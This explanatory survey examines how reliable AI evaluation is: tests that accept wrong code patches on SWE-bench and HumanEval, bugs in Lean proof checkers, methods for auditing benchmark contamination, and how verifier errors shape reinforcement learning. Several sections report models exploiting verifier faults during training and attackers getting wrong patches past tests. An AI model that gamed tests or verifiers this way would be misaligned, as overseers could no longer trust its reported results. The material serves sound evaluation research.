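Finding false accepts requires rechecking programs that have already passed. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) did this for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, by generating more test inputs. Gupta and Joshi report that the expanded set had 80 times as many tests and that models' success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on how many attempts they had.

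Wrong reference solutions also affected about 11% of the problems. The usual check, that the reference passes the tests, missed these errors because the solutions had passed the original tests. The expected answers for new inputs usually come from running the reference, so unless someone repairs a wrong reference first, a larger test suite will require wrong answers on more inputs.

Stricter tests are also sometimes wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MBPP, another set of short problems, in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of samples that extended tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of these samples were wrong, so the original tests' mistakes were about half as common as the raw comparison suggests.

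In SWE-bench, some wrong patches pass because the tests cover only part of the program. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a task from the web framework Django that involves changing escape(), a function that makes text safe to display on a web page. Another function, urlize(), turns web addresses into links and needs a matching change. A patch that changes only escape() passes every test because the developer's tests never run urlize().

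*SWE-ABS* (2026) searches for such gaps across SWE-bench Verified. It first generates tests for code that the original fix affects. It then writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and adds new tests that reject them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or about 20%, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026). Before measuring this, the developers inspected all 500 tasks and revised or removed new tests in 53 of them because those tests depended on particular behavior of the reference patch. Otherwise, the new tests would have rejected some correct patches, which would then have been miscounted as false accepts by the original tests.

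*SWE-Proof* (2026) gives a higher figure. An automated auditor tried to write a test that the reference patch would pass and the model's patch would fail, and succeeded for 26.8% of patches that had passed the benchmark's own tests. This method counts any difference from the reference as an error. If the issue leaves some behavior open, a patch can differ from the reference and still be correct, which would make the figure too high. But the auditor can't detect a mistake that a patch shares with the reference, which would make it too low.

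Deliberate searching finds more gaps in the tests. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which an attacker could get a patch known to be wrong past the tests on 18.4% of sampled Verified tasks with one attempt, and on 28.5% with repeated attempts. These rates don't measure how often an honest attempt passes by mistake. These gaps matter more when the tests supply the rewards for training.

Maintainers can judge a patch without the tests or the reference. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organization METR asked four maintainers from three of the 12 projects to review 296 patches by five models. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR estimates that they would have merged only about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after adjusting for inconsistency in their decisions.

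To make the adjustment, METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written patches that had already been merged. They accepted 68% of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A raw rate of 34% becomes 50%. This is Rogan and Gladen's correction under the assumption that maintainers accept no bad patches. If they accepted 10% of bad patches, the same raw rate would become 41%. With only 47 patches, the 68% is uncertain by about 13 points in either direction.

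That 68% is also a reason to doubt the merge, which is the only outside evidence that SWE-bench's reference solutions are right. On a second review, maintainers did not accept almost a third of the solutions sampled. Most of the rejected ones probably weren't bad. The maintainers judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, and they were reviewing old code without their usual automatic checks.

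The number of rejected AI patches that count as false accepts depends on what the tests are meant to check. Some of the patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, but others were just verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A patch that works but is untidy was correctly accepted if the tests are only meant to check whether it resolves the issue. It is a false accept if they are meant to check whether the project could use it, which is the standard behind the estimate of about half.

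METR's main analysis also assumes that the tests never reject a patch that a maintainer would merge. One reason it gives is that engineers had already screened Verified for unfair tests, although OpenAI had published the flaws in that screening two weeks earlier. METR tested the assumption on 31 failed patches covering 27 issues and found a valid patch for only one issue.

This seems to conflict with the many unfair tests in OpenAI's sample. The discrepancy may arise partly because a strict test changes the result only when the model writes a valid fix, and many failed patches are wrong. The sample is also small enough that the true share of issues could be as high as 19%.

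### Checking a verifier with more than one solution

Running a verifier on the reference solution can catch serious faults. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of the tests language models wrote for code repairs were defective and rejected the reference patch. But the check is weak when the same developer wrote both the tests and the solution. The developer will normally adjust one or the other until the tests pass, so the reference passes even if the tests would reject every other correct solution.

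Suppose 30% of test suites are too strict, and each of these rejects half of all valid solutions other than its own reference. Requiring the reference to pass removes none of them. A second valid solution, written independently, would be rejected by half of them. Of the suites that accept it, 18% are too strict, and of those that accept three such solutions, 5% are. The benefit is smaller if the new solutions resemble the reference. Plausible wrong solutions can expose lenient tests in the same way. SWE-bench's filters required the tests to reject the unrepaired code, which is usually the easiest wrong solution to catch.

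*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,301 tasks in which AI agents use professional engineering software. Many different designs can meet the same requirements, so a verifier that compared each one with the reference could reject valid designs. Before running the verifiers, the task authors decided which alternative and defective submissions should pass, and a second annotator reviewed those decisions without relying on the verifiers' results. The verifiers accepted all 96 sampled reference solutions and all 85 valid alternatives, and rejected all 42 defective submissions.

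All 96 references and 85 alternatives passed, but this is weaker evidence than a perfect score suggests. The references passed after review and repair, so their success shows only that the repairs were complete. The alternatives are better evidence, because 85 acceptances in a row would be unlikely if the verifiers rejected more than about 3.5% of such solutions. But the alternatives cover a narrow range, since 80 of them tested whether a different simulation program was acceptable and the other five came from a single type of design task.

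The defective submissions were easy to reject. Half were empty, and the other half stated results without including the files behind them. A program that only checked whether the right files existed would have caught all 42. The test therefore provides almost no evidence about near misses, such as a bracket that has the right shape but is slightly too weak. To get that evidence, Gao and colleagues would need engineers to produce defects like those agents make.

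*SWEPatchTest* (2026) comes closer to this for code. It evaluates model-written test suites by running them on several correct and several incorrect patches for the same issue. The starting set of 1,144 tasks includes all 731 public tasks from Pro, so a language model first screens out tasks whose official tests are weak or tied to one implementation. But OpenAI's agents overlooked many of the weak tests that engineers noticed, and this model may do the same.

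### What a checked proof establishes

A formal proof avoids the problem of untested inputs. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and its kernel checks that each step follows from the rules. Once the kernel accepts a proof, the result holds in every case the formal statement covers. No finite set of tests can establish that for a program with unlimited inputs.

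The kernel is itself a program, and in July 2026 it turned out to have a bug that made it possible to prove anything. Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. The developers issued a fix an hour after receiving a report of the cause, according to their account as quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

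A second, independent checker called nanoda did not have the same bug but had a different one, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both, as The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) explains. Independent checkers protect well against accidental errors, since a proof is unlikely to run into two unrelated bugs by chance, but less well against someone who searches for a proof that exploits bugs in both.

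Other faults have come from the software around the kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a command in older versions of Lean that could report success for a theorem the kernel had not properly checked. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug, which Lean's developers have also since fixed. When an up-to-date kernel accepts an ordinary proof, that verdict is still about as close to error-free as any in AI evaluation.

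Mistakes are much easier to make in the statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem, that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The formal version uses natural numbers, which include zero in Lean, so it is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, but no valid proof of it can exist, so anyone who tried to prove it would eventually discover the mistake. An error that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof then succeeds and doesn't reveal the mistake.

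In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena estimates that about 38 of the 290 results with code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, this check was still incomplete for many of the papers, although Xena saw no reason to expect failures. The proofs do establish the formal statements, but a person still needs to read each statement, which an expert can usually do quickly.

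Some statements are too long for that. A formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a major problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Lean's main library does not yet contain. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked the hardest ones carefully.

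Xena considers the proof itself the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. If the definition of one group on the list were wrong, the real group would probably be missing, so the claim that the list is complete would be false and could not be proved. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, and a successful proof would not expose it.

Benchmarks for AI provers contain many faulty statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all. The checks gave 4,833 warnings, including 398 confirmed by a machine-checkable certificate. The versions overlap and many warnings are false alarms, so these counts are not error rates. Half of the 398 arose because one benchmark, ProverBench, declared statements as axioms, which a prover can "prove" by citing them. Other warnings concern Lean's arithmetic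 conventions. For example, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers.

These faults can move scores in either direction. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove. Of two models that had solved none of the originals, one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. Other statements were weaker than intended, and repairing them lowered models' success rates. In a benchmark with both kinds of fault, the errors may partly cancel, so a plausible overall score is not evidence that the problems are sound.

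Sometimes the original mathematics is wrong, and even a faithful translation into Lean would preserve the mistake. One ProverBench problem gives the solutions of *x*² + *y*² − 1 = 4*xy* by the formula *x* + *u*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where *u* = *y* − 2*x*. But *x* = 0 and *y* = 1 satisfy the equation and make the left side of the formula √3, which is not a power of 2 + √3. The correct formula is *u* + *x*√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ.

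The audit also contains an error. According to the audit, an exercise about linear maps needs the assumption that a space has finite dimension, which the formal version leaves out. But the result also holds in infinite dimensions, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement. So the formal statement is true and somewhat more general than the original.

Language models can help find bad statements, but people have to sort through the results. On a set of 92 problems, GPT-5.2 detected 91% of the faults, but about three-quarters of its warnings were false alarms. A suspiciously easy proof can be a better clue. The AI system Aristotle solved one of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems in a weaker formulation than Erdős had intended, and nobody had noticed the difference until the trivial proof appeared.

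Formal methods can also reduce the number of wrong programs that pass. In one part of *SWE-Proof*, AI agents wrote their own specifications of what a patch should do. When the specifications were in structured English, 27.0 percentage points of the success rate came from patches that the auditor could still distinguish from the reference, compared with 0.1 points when the specifications were formal. However, a formally verified patch that behaves exactly like the reference will also repeat any mistakes the reference contains.

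## Whether contamination audits can themselves be checked

Even with perfect tests, a score is misleading if the model saw the solutions during training. Auditors have several methods for detecting such contamination. To find out how often each method is right, they need to test it on some texts that the model certainly saw and similar texts that it certainly didn't. Developers of leading models seldom publish their training data, so researchers have often guessed which texts belong in which group.

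### Ways to look for contamination

The most direct contamination audit is a search of the training data for the benchmark's text. This requires access to the data and a rule for how much matching text counts. The check for GPT-4 looked for 50 matching characters in a row and the one for Llama 3 for eight matching tokens (words or parts of words), according to Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. Finding no match doesn't show that the model can't recite the text. Liu and colleagues trained a model, found passages that it could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages. Some had survived as near-copies or fragments, and others were easy to predict, such as counting. A much stricter filter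 reduced the figure to about 1%. Proving that an overlap search catches everything that matters would require retraining the model in this way, which is very expensive for a large model.

*Membership inference* means guessing from a model's confidence whether it was trained on a text, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they trained on. But they also assign high probabilities to text that is easy to predict, so a flag can count as proof only if we know how often the detector flags text the model hasn't trained on. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that nobody can measure this for ordinary text and a commercial model, because it would mean retraining the model without that text. Comparing the text with unpublished alternatives doesn't solve the problem. If J. K. Rowling had chosen between "Harry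 Potter" and "Leo Osborne" at random, a model that had never trained on her books would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter," because many web pages discuss him.

The order test in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (2023) avoids this difficulty for some benchmarks. If the examples are in no particular order, a model that has never seen the file should assign the published order no higher probability than any other. If an auditor compares it with 99 random shuffles, the published order would rank first by chance only 1% of the time. The false positive rate follows from the shuffling, so the auditor doesn't need a set of unseen texts. The test worked on models as small as 1.4 billion parameters and on test sets of only 1,000 examples. But it would miss a model that trained on the same examples in a different order, and it requires probabilities that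 many commercial services don't reveal.

Auditors can also rewrite a benchmark or write a new version of it. If a model's score drops, it may have been relying on its memory of the original, but the new version may also be harder. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) notes that one such test depends on the quality of the rewriting. Validating the method would require showing that models that have seen neither version do equally well on both. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) instead corrects the mistakes in an answer key. A model that had memorized the old key should then lose accuracy on the corrected items. The paper found no sign of this, although the test can't detect memorized answers that were already correct. Repairing a benchmark may also leave it contaminated. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks and stops agents from looking up solutions during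 the test, but the original fixes are older than the models and may be in their training data.

An auditor can ask a model to recite a solution. If the model recites a long, unpredictable passage from a short prompt, that is strong evidence of memorization, because it would almost never happen by chance. Shorter details are easier to guess, so the auditor needs to compare the results with those from outside the benchmark. In one study that *Cross-Context Verification* cites, models named the right file paths up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench, but also up to 53% of the time for files from outside it, so much of the 76% could be good guessing. *SWE Atlas* (2026) instead compared agents' successful solutions with the reference solutions and found them too different to be word-for-word copies. A close match would not have proved memorization, because a task description can contain its own solution.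 Another study cited in *Cross-Context Verification* found the solution in the issue's text or comments for about a third of successful SWE-bench patches.

### Labels guessed from dates

Most work on validating detectors has concerned membership inference. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) found in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* that it barely beat guessing in most settings. Where it had seemed to work, the texts used in training often came from a different period than the texts that weren't.

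One widely used test set, WikiMIA, treats Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 as seen and pages from after the start of 2023 as unseen. These labels may well be right for a model trained in between, but the two groups also differ in what they discuss. Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, built classifiers that look only at the text and never query the model. They beat the best published detectors on all eight test sets they examined, including these four:

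| Test set | Measure | Best detector | Without the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Seen texts found, at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| Gutenberg books | Seen texts found, at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |
| BookMIA | Chance of ranking a seen text above an unseen one | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Scientific papers from adjacent months | Seen texts found, at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |

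Checking for dates alone found 52.3% of the seen pages in WikiMIA. Even a one-month gap leaves clues. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as February's to contain the model's name or a label from a conference with a deadline that month. A detector that does well on such data may have learned to recognize old text.

In *CheckMIABench*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) labeled which texts a model had read without guessing. They used open models that come with saved versions from partway through training and a record of the order in which the models read their data. Because that order was random, texts from before and after a saved version differ only in whether the model had read them yet. Classifiers that ignored the model now did no better than chance, as they should. The six published detectors also did no better than chance on models with up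 to 2.8 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues cite a stronger method that does work, but it requires training many comparison models.

Pooling weak evidence from a whole dataset should help, but it raises the same problem. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three methods of this kind on 25 models and got the right result in only 201 of 335 cases. One method compares a suspect dataset with one that the model hasn't seen. The open model OLMo 2 had trained on the training questions of the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but not on those of MMLU or DROP. For all three sizes of the model, the method flagged the training questions of all three benchmarks and cleared all the test questions, so 12 of its 18 verdicts were correct. But its *J* on the training questions was zero, because it flagged unseen ones as often as seen ones. Zarzecki and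 colleagues suggest that it was responding to differences in difficulty or style between training and test questions.

*Uncovering the Tells* (Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer detector that needs only a model's ordinary output. It tests how well the model predicts selected words of a document with and without related documents in the prompt. The related documents usually improve predictions of unfamiliar text but can worsen predictions of memorized text. Across 11 models, the detector had on average a 95% chance of ranking a seen dataset above an unseen one. But the unseen datasets were again newer than the training data. Lau and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a difference in topic wouldn't easily explain why relevant context makes some predictions worse.

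CoDeC, an older method based on the same idea, did almost equally well on their data. But when Zarzecki and colleagues gave it closely matched seen and unseen parts of the same collections, it flagged everything. Lau and colleagues consider such matched sets unsuitable because the two parts share so much wording. That objection is reasonable if the question is whether a model trained on a certain kind of text, but someone auditing a benchmark usually needs to know whether the model saw those particular questions.

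### Whether detection survives later training

A detector that works on a newly contaminated model may fail after the model's developer trains it further. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*. They trained a model on a random half of the questions from six benchmarks, along with worked answers from a stronger model, so they knew which questions it had seen. This raised its average score to 47.2%, compared with 38.4% for a model trained only on clean data. The best of ten detectors had an AUROC of 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing.

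After a short period of reinforcement learning on clean data, that detector's AUROC fell to 0.80. Several other detectors approached 0.5 as the training continued. The model still benefited from the contamination, scoring 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for a model that was clean at both stages. Wang and colleagues traced most of the drop in detection to clipping, the usual limit on how far each training step can change the model. The AUROC of a detector based on the model's confidence fell by 14 points with clipping and by about two without it.

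Detection was even harder when contamination came at the end of training. Training on benchmark questions raised one reasoning model's average score from 48.4% to 60.1%, yet almost all the detectors performed close to chance. The model had also become more confident on the unseen half of the questions, which resembled the half it had seen.

Lau and colleagues found that their detector worked about as well after models were fine-tuned on examples or preferences, except for a modest decline on one model. These results don't conflict with those of Wang and colleagues, because the detector tested for whole collections from the models' original training, and the later training did not include the kind of reinforcement learning that hid the evidence in Wang and colleagues' experiments. It would still be unwise to rely on a detector for a reasoning model just because it worked on an earlier version.

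### Texts planted on purpose

Detectors can be checked much more reliably against texts planted at random. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in a model's training data, after removing documents that already contained the planted material. The seen and unseen questions therefore had no other systematic difference, and anyone can use the models to measure how often a detector is right. The results also show that a text's presence in the data does not guarantee memorization. Models remembered a planted text less well when the rest of the data was larger, and could forget one that appeared only early in training.

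The effect of contamination on scores also varies with the number of copies in the training data. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, planted benchmark questions with their answers. Four copies raised a model's score on those questions by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19 points. A detector could therefore correctly report contamination that has little effect on the score.

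In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) planted four copies of each of 200 questions in training data, in different forms. Exact copies left the clearest trace and paraphrases left a weaker one. Answers without their questions left no trace that the detector could find. A matching model trained without those answers showed the same small change that had looked like a trace of them.

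They also calculate how much contamination an audit is likely to notice. Let *e* be the difference between the detector's average scores on seen and unseen items, in standard deviations of the unseen scores, and let *m* be the number of items. For an 80% chance of detection with a 5% false positive rate, the contaminated share of the benchmark must be at least about

2.49 / (*e*√*m*).

With 500 tasks and an *e* of 0.5, an audit has an 80% chance of detecting contamination only if the model has seen at least 22% of the tasks, or about 111. An audit that finds nothing could easily have missed dozens of memorized tasks. If *e* were 0.1, the chance of detection would be below 80% even if the model had seen every task. The formula is also too optimistic for small audits. In all nine cases that passed a check for differences in the text, audits whose size was calculated with the formula detected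 contamination less than 80% of the time. The formula is even harder to use on a commercial model, because outsiders usually have no matched seen and unseen items for estimating *e*.

People who publish a new benchmark can put markers in it to test later whether a model was trained on it. *DyePack* (2025) ties each marker to a randomly chosen output. With eight markers and ten possible outputs for each, a model that never saw the benchmark has a 0.5% chance of giving the chosen output for four or more markers. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar test using random strings hidden in published text. It is too late to do this for SWE-bench, whose tasks were already public.

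### OpenAI's audit as a chain

The audit that OpenAI published in February 2026 tested for contamination through recitation. OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview on every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, reference patch and tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. After each turn, a judge model rated how much the answer revealed about the task, from "none" to "strong." In strong cases, a second judge model checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. People then reviewed the strong cases that OpenAI published.

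| Link | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A vague first answer that hides real knowledge | Memories that 15 turns don't bring out |
| First judge | Answers with nothing specific to the task | Good guesses that look like memories |
| Second judge | Answers that GPT-5 gave away | Memories that the first judge rated too low |
| Human reviewers | Either judge's mistakes in the cases they read | Mistakes in all the other cases |

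The last two links can remove false alarms but can't recover a missed memory. If GPT-5 draws out 70% of real memories, the first judge rates 80% of those as strong, and the second judge keeps 90% of those, the chain finds only about half of the contamination. The 15 turns also give a clean model more chances to guess correctly. If it had a 3% chance per turn of guessing well enough to earn a strong rating, and the turns were independent, it would have a 37% chance of earning at least one strong rating. The later links would have to remove these false alarms.

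The published examples passed every check, but some are stronger evidence than others. In the strongest, GPT-5 gave Gemini only a task ID, and Gemini produced the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change, which would be very hard to guess.

Claude quoted a comment and several lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy. The fix deleted those lines, and the benchmark shows the code from before the fix to every model attempting the task. The quotation is good evidence that Claude had seen Astropy's code, but weaker evidence that it had seen the solution.

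OpenAI describes GPT-5.2's answer as the "exact gold patch," meaning the reference patch. The two added lines match, but GPT-5.2 put them in a different place. The reference patch first looks for a missing username under an alternative name, such as an email field, and stops only if that fails. GPT-5.2's version stops before looking, so it could break some logins that the reference patch allows. GPT-5's hint had also supplied half of the condition in those lines. GPT-5.2 may have partly memorized the patch or made a good guess.

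A control would help to separate these possibilities. OpenAI could run the same procedure on comparable fixes written after the models' training and count how many earn a strong rating. To measure how often the audit misses memorized solutions, it could test models deliberately trained on known solutions. The closest it came to a control was running the audit on SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases and no complete patch. But Pro's tasks are longer, which may also make their patches harder to recite. OpenAI's conclusion that all the models had seen at least some of the tasks or solutions is probably true, but the audit doesn't give a reliable estimate of how many they had seen.

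### When errors cancel

The clearest sign that memory affected scores came from an ordinary attempt at a task. The tests for one change to Django required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI gives this example when discussing the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. In such cases, the tests reject most correct solutions, but contamination helps the model pass.

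Suppose a model can correctly solve 80% of tasks, but the tests for 16 of a benchmark's 100 tasks reject correct solutions. The model passes 80% of the other 84 and scores 67%. If it has memorized the details that the tests require for half of the broken tasks, it passes eight more and scores 75%. This is closer to its true skill of 80%, but only because contamination partly offsets the error from the broken tests. Removing the contamination without repairing the tests would make the score less accurate.

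More generally, let *q* be the share of broken tasks, *s* the model's true skill and *r* the share of broken tasks that it passes from memory. If memory makes no difference on the other tasks, the score is (1 − *q*)*s* + *qr*, and its error is

*q*(*r* − *s*).

The errors cancel fully only if the model recalls broken tasks at the same rate as it can solve tasks without recall. Nothing makes these rates equal, since the solve rate depends on the model's ability, while the recall rate depends on what was in its training data, how often it appeared and what training came afterward.

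This is especially harmful when comparing models. Suppose a second model has a true skill of 85% and has memorized none of the broken tasks. It scores 71%, so the first model appears four points better when it is five points worse. If neither had memorized anything, both scores would have been too low, but the order would have been right. With 16% of tasks broken, a model can make up for a five-point disadvantage in skill by memorizing about 26 percentage points more of the broken tasks than its rival.

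One remedy is to drop the tasks that a model seems to have memorized. *SWE Atlas* reports that Anthropic does this for SWE-bench before publishing its main scores. But if each developer drops only the tasks that its own model memorized, the first model in the example scores 73% on 92 tasks and still beats the second model's 71% on all 100. Dropping the same eight tasks for both gives 73% and 78%, which restores the correct order.

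*FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark for designing optimization algorithms, uses this second approach. It asked models to describe the method in a published paper from its title alone, then dropped every task that any model seemed to recognize, leaving 74 of the 180 tasks. Some middle-ranked models changed places, but the leaders did not. This makes it less likely that memory explains their lead, although a model may have remembered a solution without recognizing the paper's title.

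## What happens when a system is trained against the chain

During training, a verifier judges thousands of the model's own attempts, and training makes the kinds of attempts it accepts more common, including those it accepts by mistake. A verifier error that hardly affects an average score can therefore come to dominate the model's behavior. This depends mostly on whether the model can learn to trigger the error.

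### Selecting outputs and searching for them

Wan and colleagues distinguish four uses of a robot verifier. A policy here is the program that controls the robot.

| Use | Where the candidates come from | What an error can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data | A fixed collection | Failed attempts enter the training data |
| Ranking policies | Ordinary sampling | Developers release the wrong version |
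| Rewarding a policy in training | A search guided by the scores | The policy satisfies the verifier without doing the task |
| Approving actions at run time | A closed loop with the policy | Damaged hardware |

A verifier's errors tend to average out when it is used to choose data or rank policies. But training and run-time approval expose the verifier to a search for high scores, which will find any mistakes it can reach.

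Suppose a judge gives its top score to a certain kind of wrong answer that makes up one in every 1,000 answers. This raises the average score by at most 0.1 points out of 100. But if a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that they include a wrong answer of this kind is 1% for ten answers, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Training can go further, because each time the model produces such an answer, training makes similar answers more likely.

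As the example shows, picking the best of many answers is a search, even if the model never changes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) cites an experiment in which picking answers this way inflated a judge's scores much as training had.

### Random errors

Random errors depend only on whether an answer is right, so right answers still earn *J* more than wrong ones on average. DeepSeek's training procedure divides this gap by σ, the standard deviation of the rewards in a group of answers, which makes the difference in advantage *J*/σ. From this, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share *w* of wrong answers to a question changes during training. In the simplest case, its rate of change is

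−η(*J*/σ)*w*²(1 − *w*)²,

where η is the learning rate. If *J* is positive, *w* shrinks toward zero, and a smaller *J* mainly makes this slower. They estimate that with a *J* of 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps. At zero, the rewards give no direction, and below zero the model gets steadily worse. Learning also never starts if *w* is 1, because a model that never gives a right answer has none to reinforce.

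Rad and colleagues tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with a verifier that made random errors at set rates. The model solved 12.8% of the validation problems before training.

| *J* | False accept rate | False reject rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
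| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when *J* was positive, barely changed when it was zero and got much worse when it was negative. The decline is surprisingly large for a *J* of −0.1. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer answers, which earned nothing if they exceeded the length limit, and that this pushed *J* down further.

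The theory also predicts that any positive *J* eventually leads to the same accuracy as a perfect verifier. The experiment can't confirm this, because every run stopped after 1,410 steps. The prediction fails if training includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original version. The model's accuracy then settles at a level that depends on *J*, so longer training alone won't make up for the verifier's errors. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, in which random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

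The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 suggest that false accepts do more harm than false rejects. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their analysis of late training, but that analysis predicts that wrong answers disappear faster when there are no false rejects, which would make false rejects more harmful. Their formula gives a better explanation for early training. On a question that the model gets right 12.8% of the time, *J*/σ is about 1.6 if all the errors are false rejects and 0.7 if they are all false accepts. When most answers are wrong, random false accepts reward many wrong answers in the group, so the few right answers stand out less.

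In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that a model could tolerate even more noise in mathematics. They picked questions at random and reversed the rewards for every answer to them, so that training favored wrong answers. With rewards reversed on 40% of questions, which makes *J* 0.2 overall, Qwen2.5-7B rose from about 5% on MATH-500 to a peak of 72.0%, compared with a peak of 75.9% with correct rewards. Training failed when they reversed the rewards on half the questions, as the theory predicts for a *J* of zero.

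But Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero accuracy when rewards were reversed on only 30% of questions, although a *J* of 0.4 should only have slowed its learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability, since Llama also did much worse than Qwen with correct rewards. In another experiment, they rewarded Qwen for using phrases typical of careful reasoning, without checking its answers. It still reached 70.2% accuracy before its answers grew long enough to hit the length limit. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from bringing out abilities the model already had, and a model without them has less protection against a bad verifier.

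Contamination may also make bad verifiers look better than they are. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer competition, and Llama models improved little or got worse. Other researchers then gave the same Qwen model the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems. Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group disputes that contamination explains everything, since it saw gains on other models too. Lv and colleagues used a different Qwen model and got similar but less steady results on two other benchmarks, so memorization probably doesn't fully explain their finding. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a new model can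 tolerate 40% noise.

The effect of random errors also depends on how they are distributed within a group. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of programming in which reversing the rewards for up to 15% of whole groups lowered performance by less than two points, while reversing them for 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, expected reversing the rewards for individual answers to do little harm. One possible reason individual reversals do more harm is that reversing a group in which every answer is wrong still leaves all the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from it. But if the verifier accepts only one of eight wrong answers, that answer gets an advantage of about +2.6, and training reinforces it strongly.

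### Errors that a model can learn to cause

A model can't learn to exploit random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied errors that depend on features of the answer that the model controls in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models to add and subtract long decimal numbers, a task where a program can compute the exact answer, and built specific faults into the verifier.

| Fault in the verifier | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
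|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing a word linked to a bad method | 0.6% | 2.0% |

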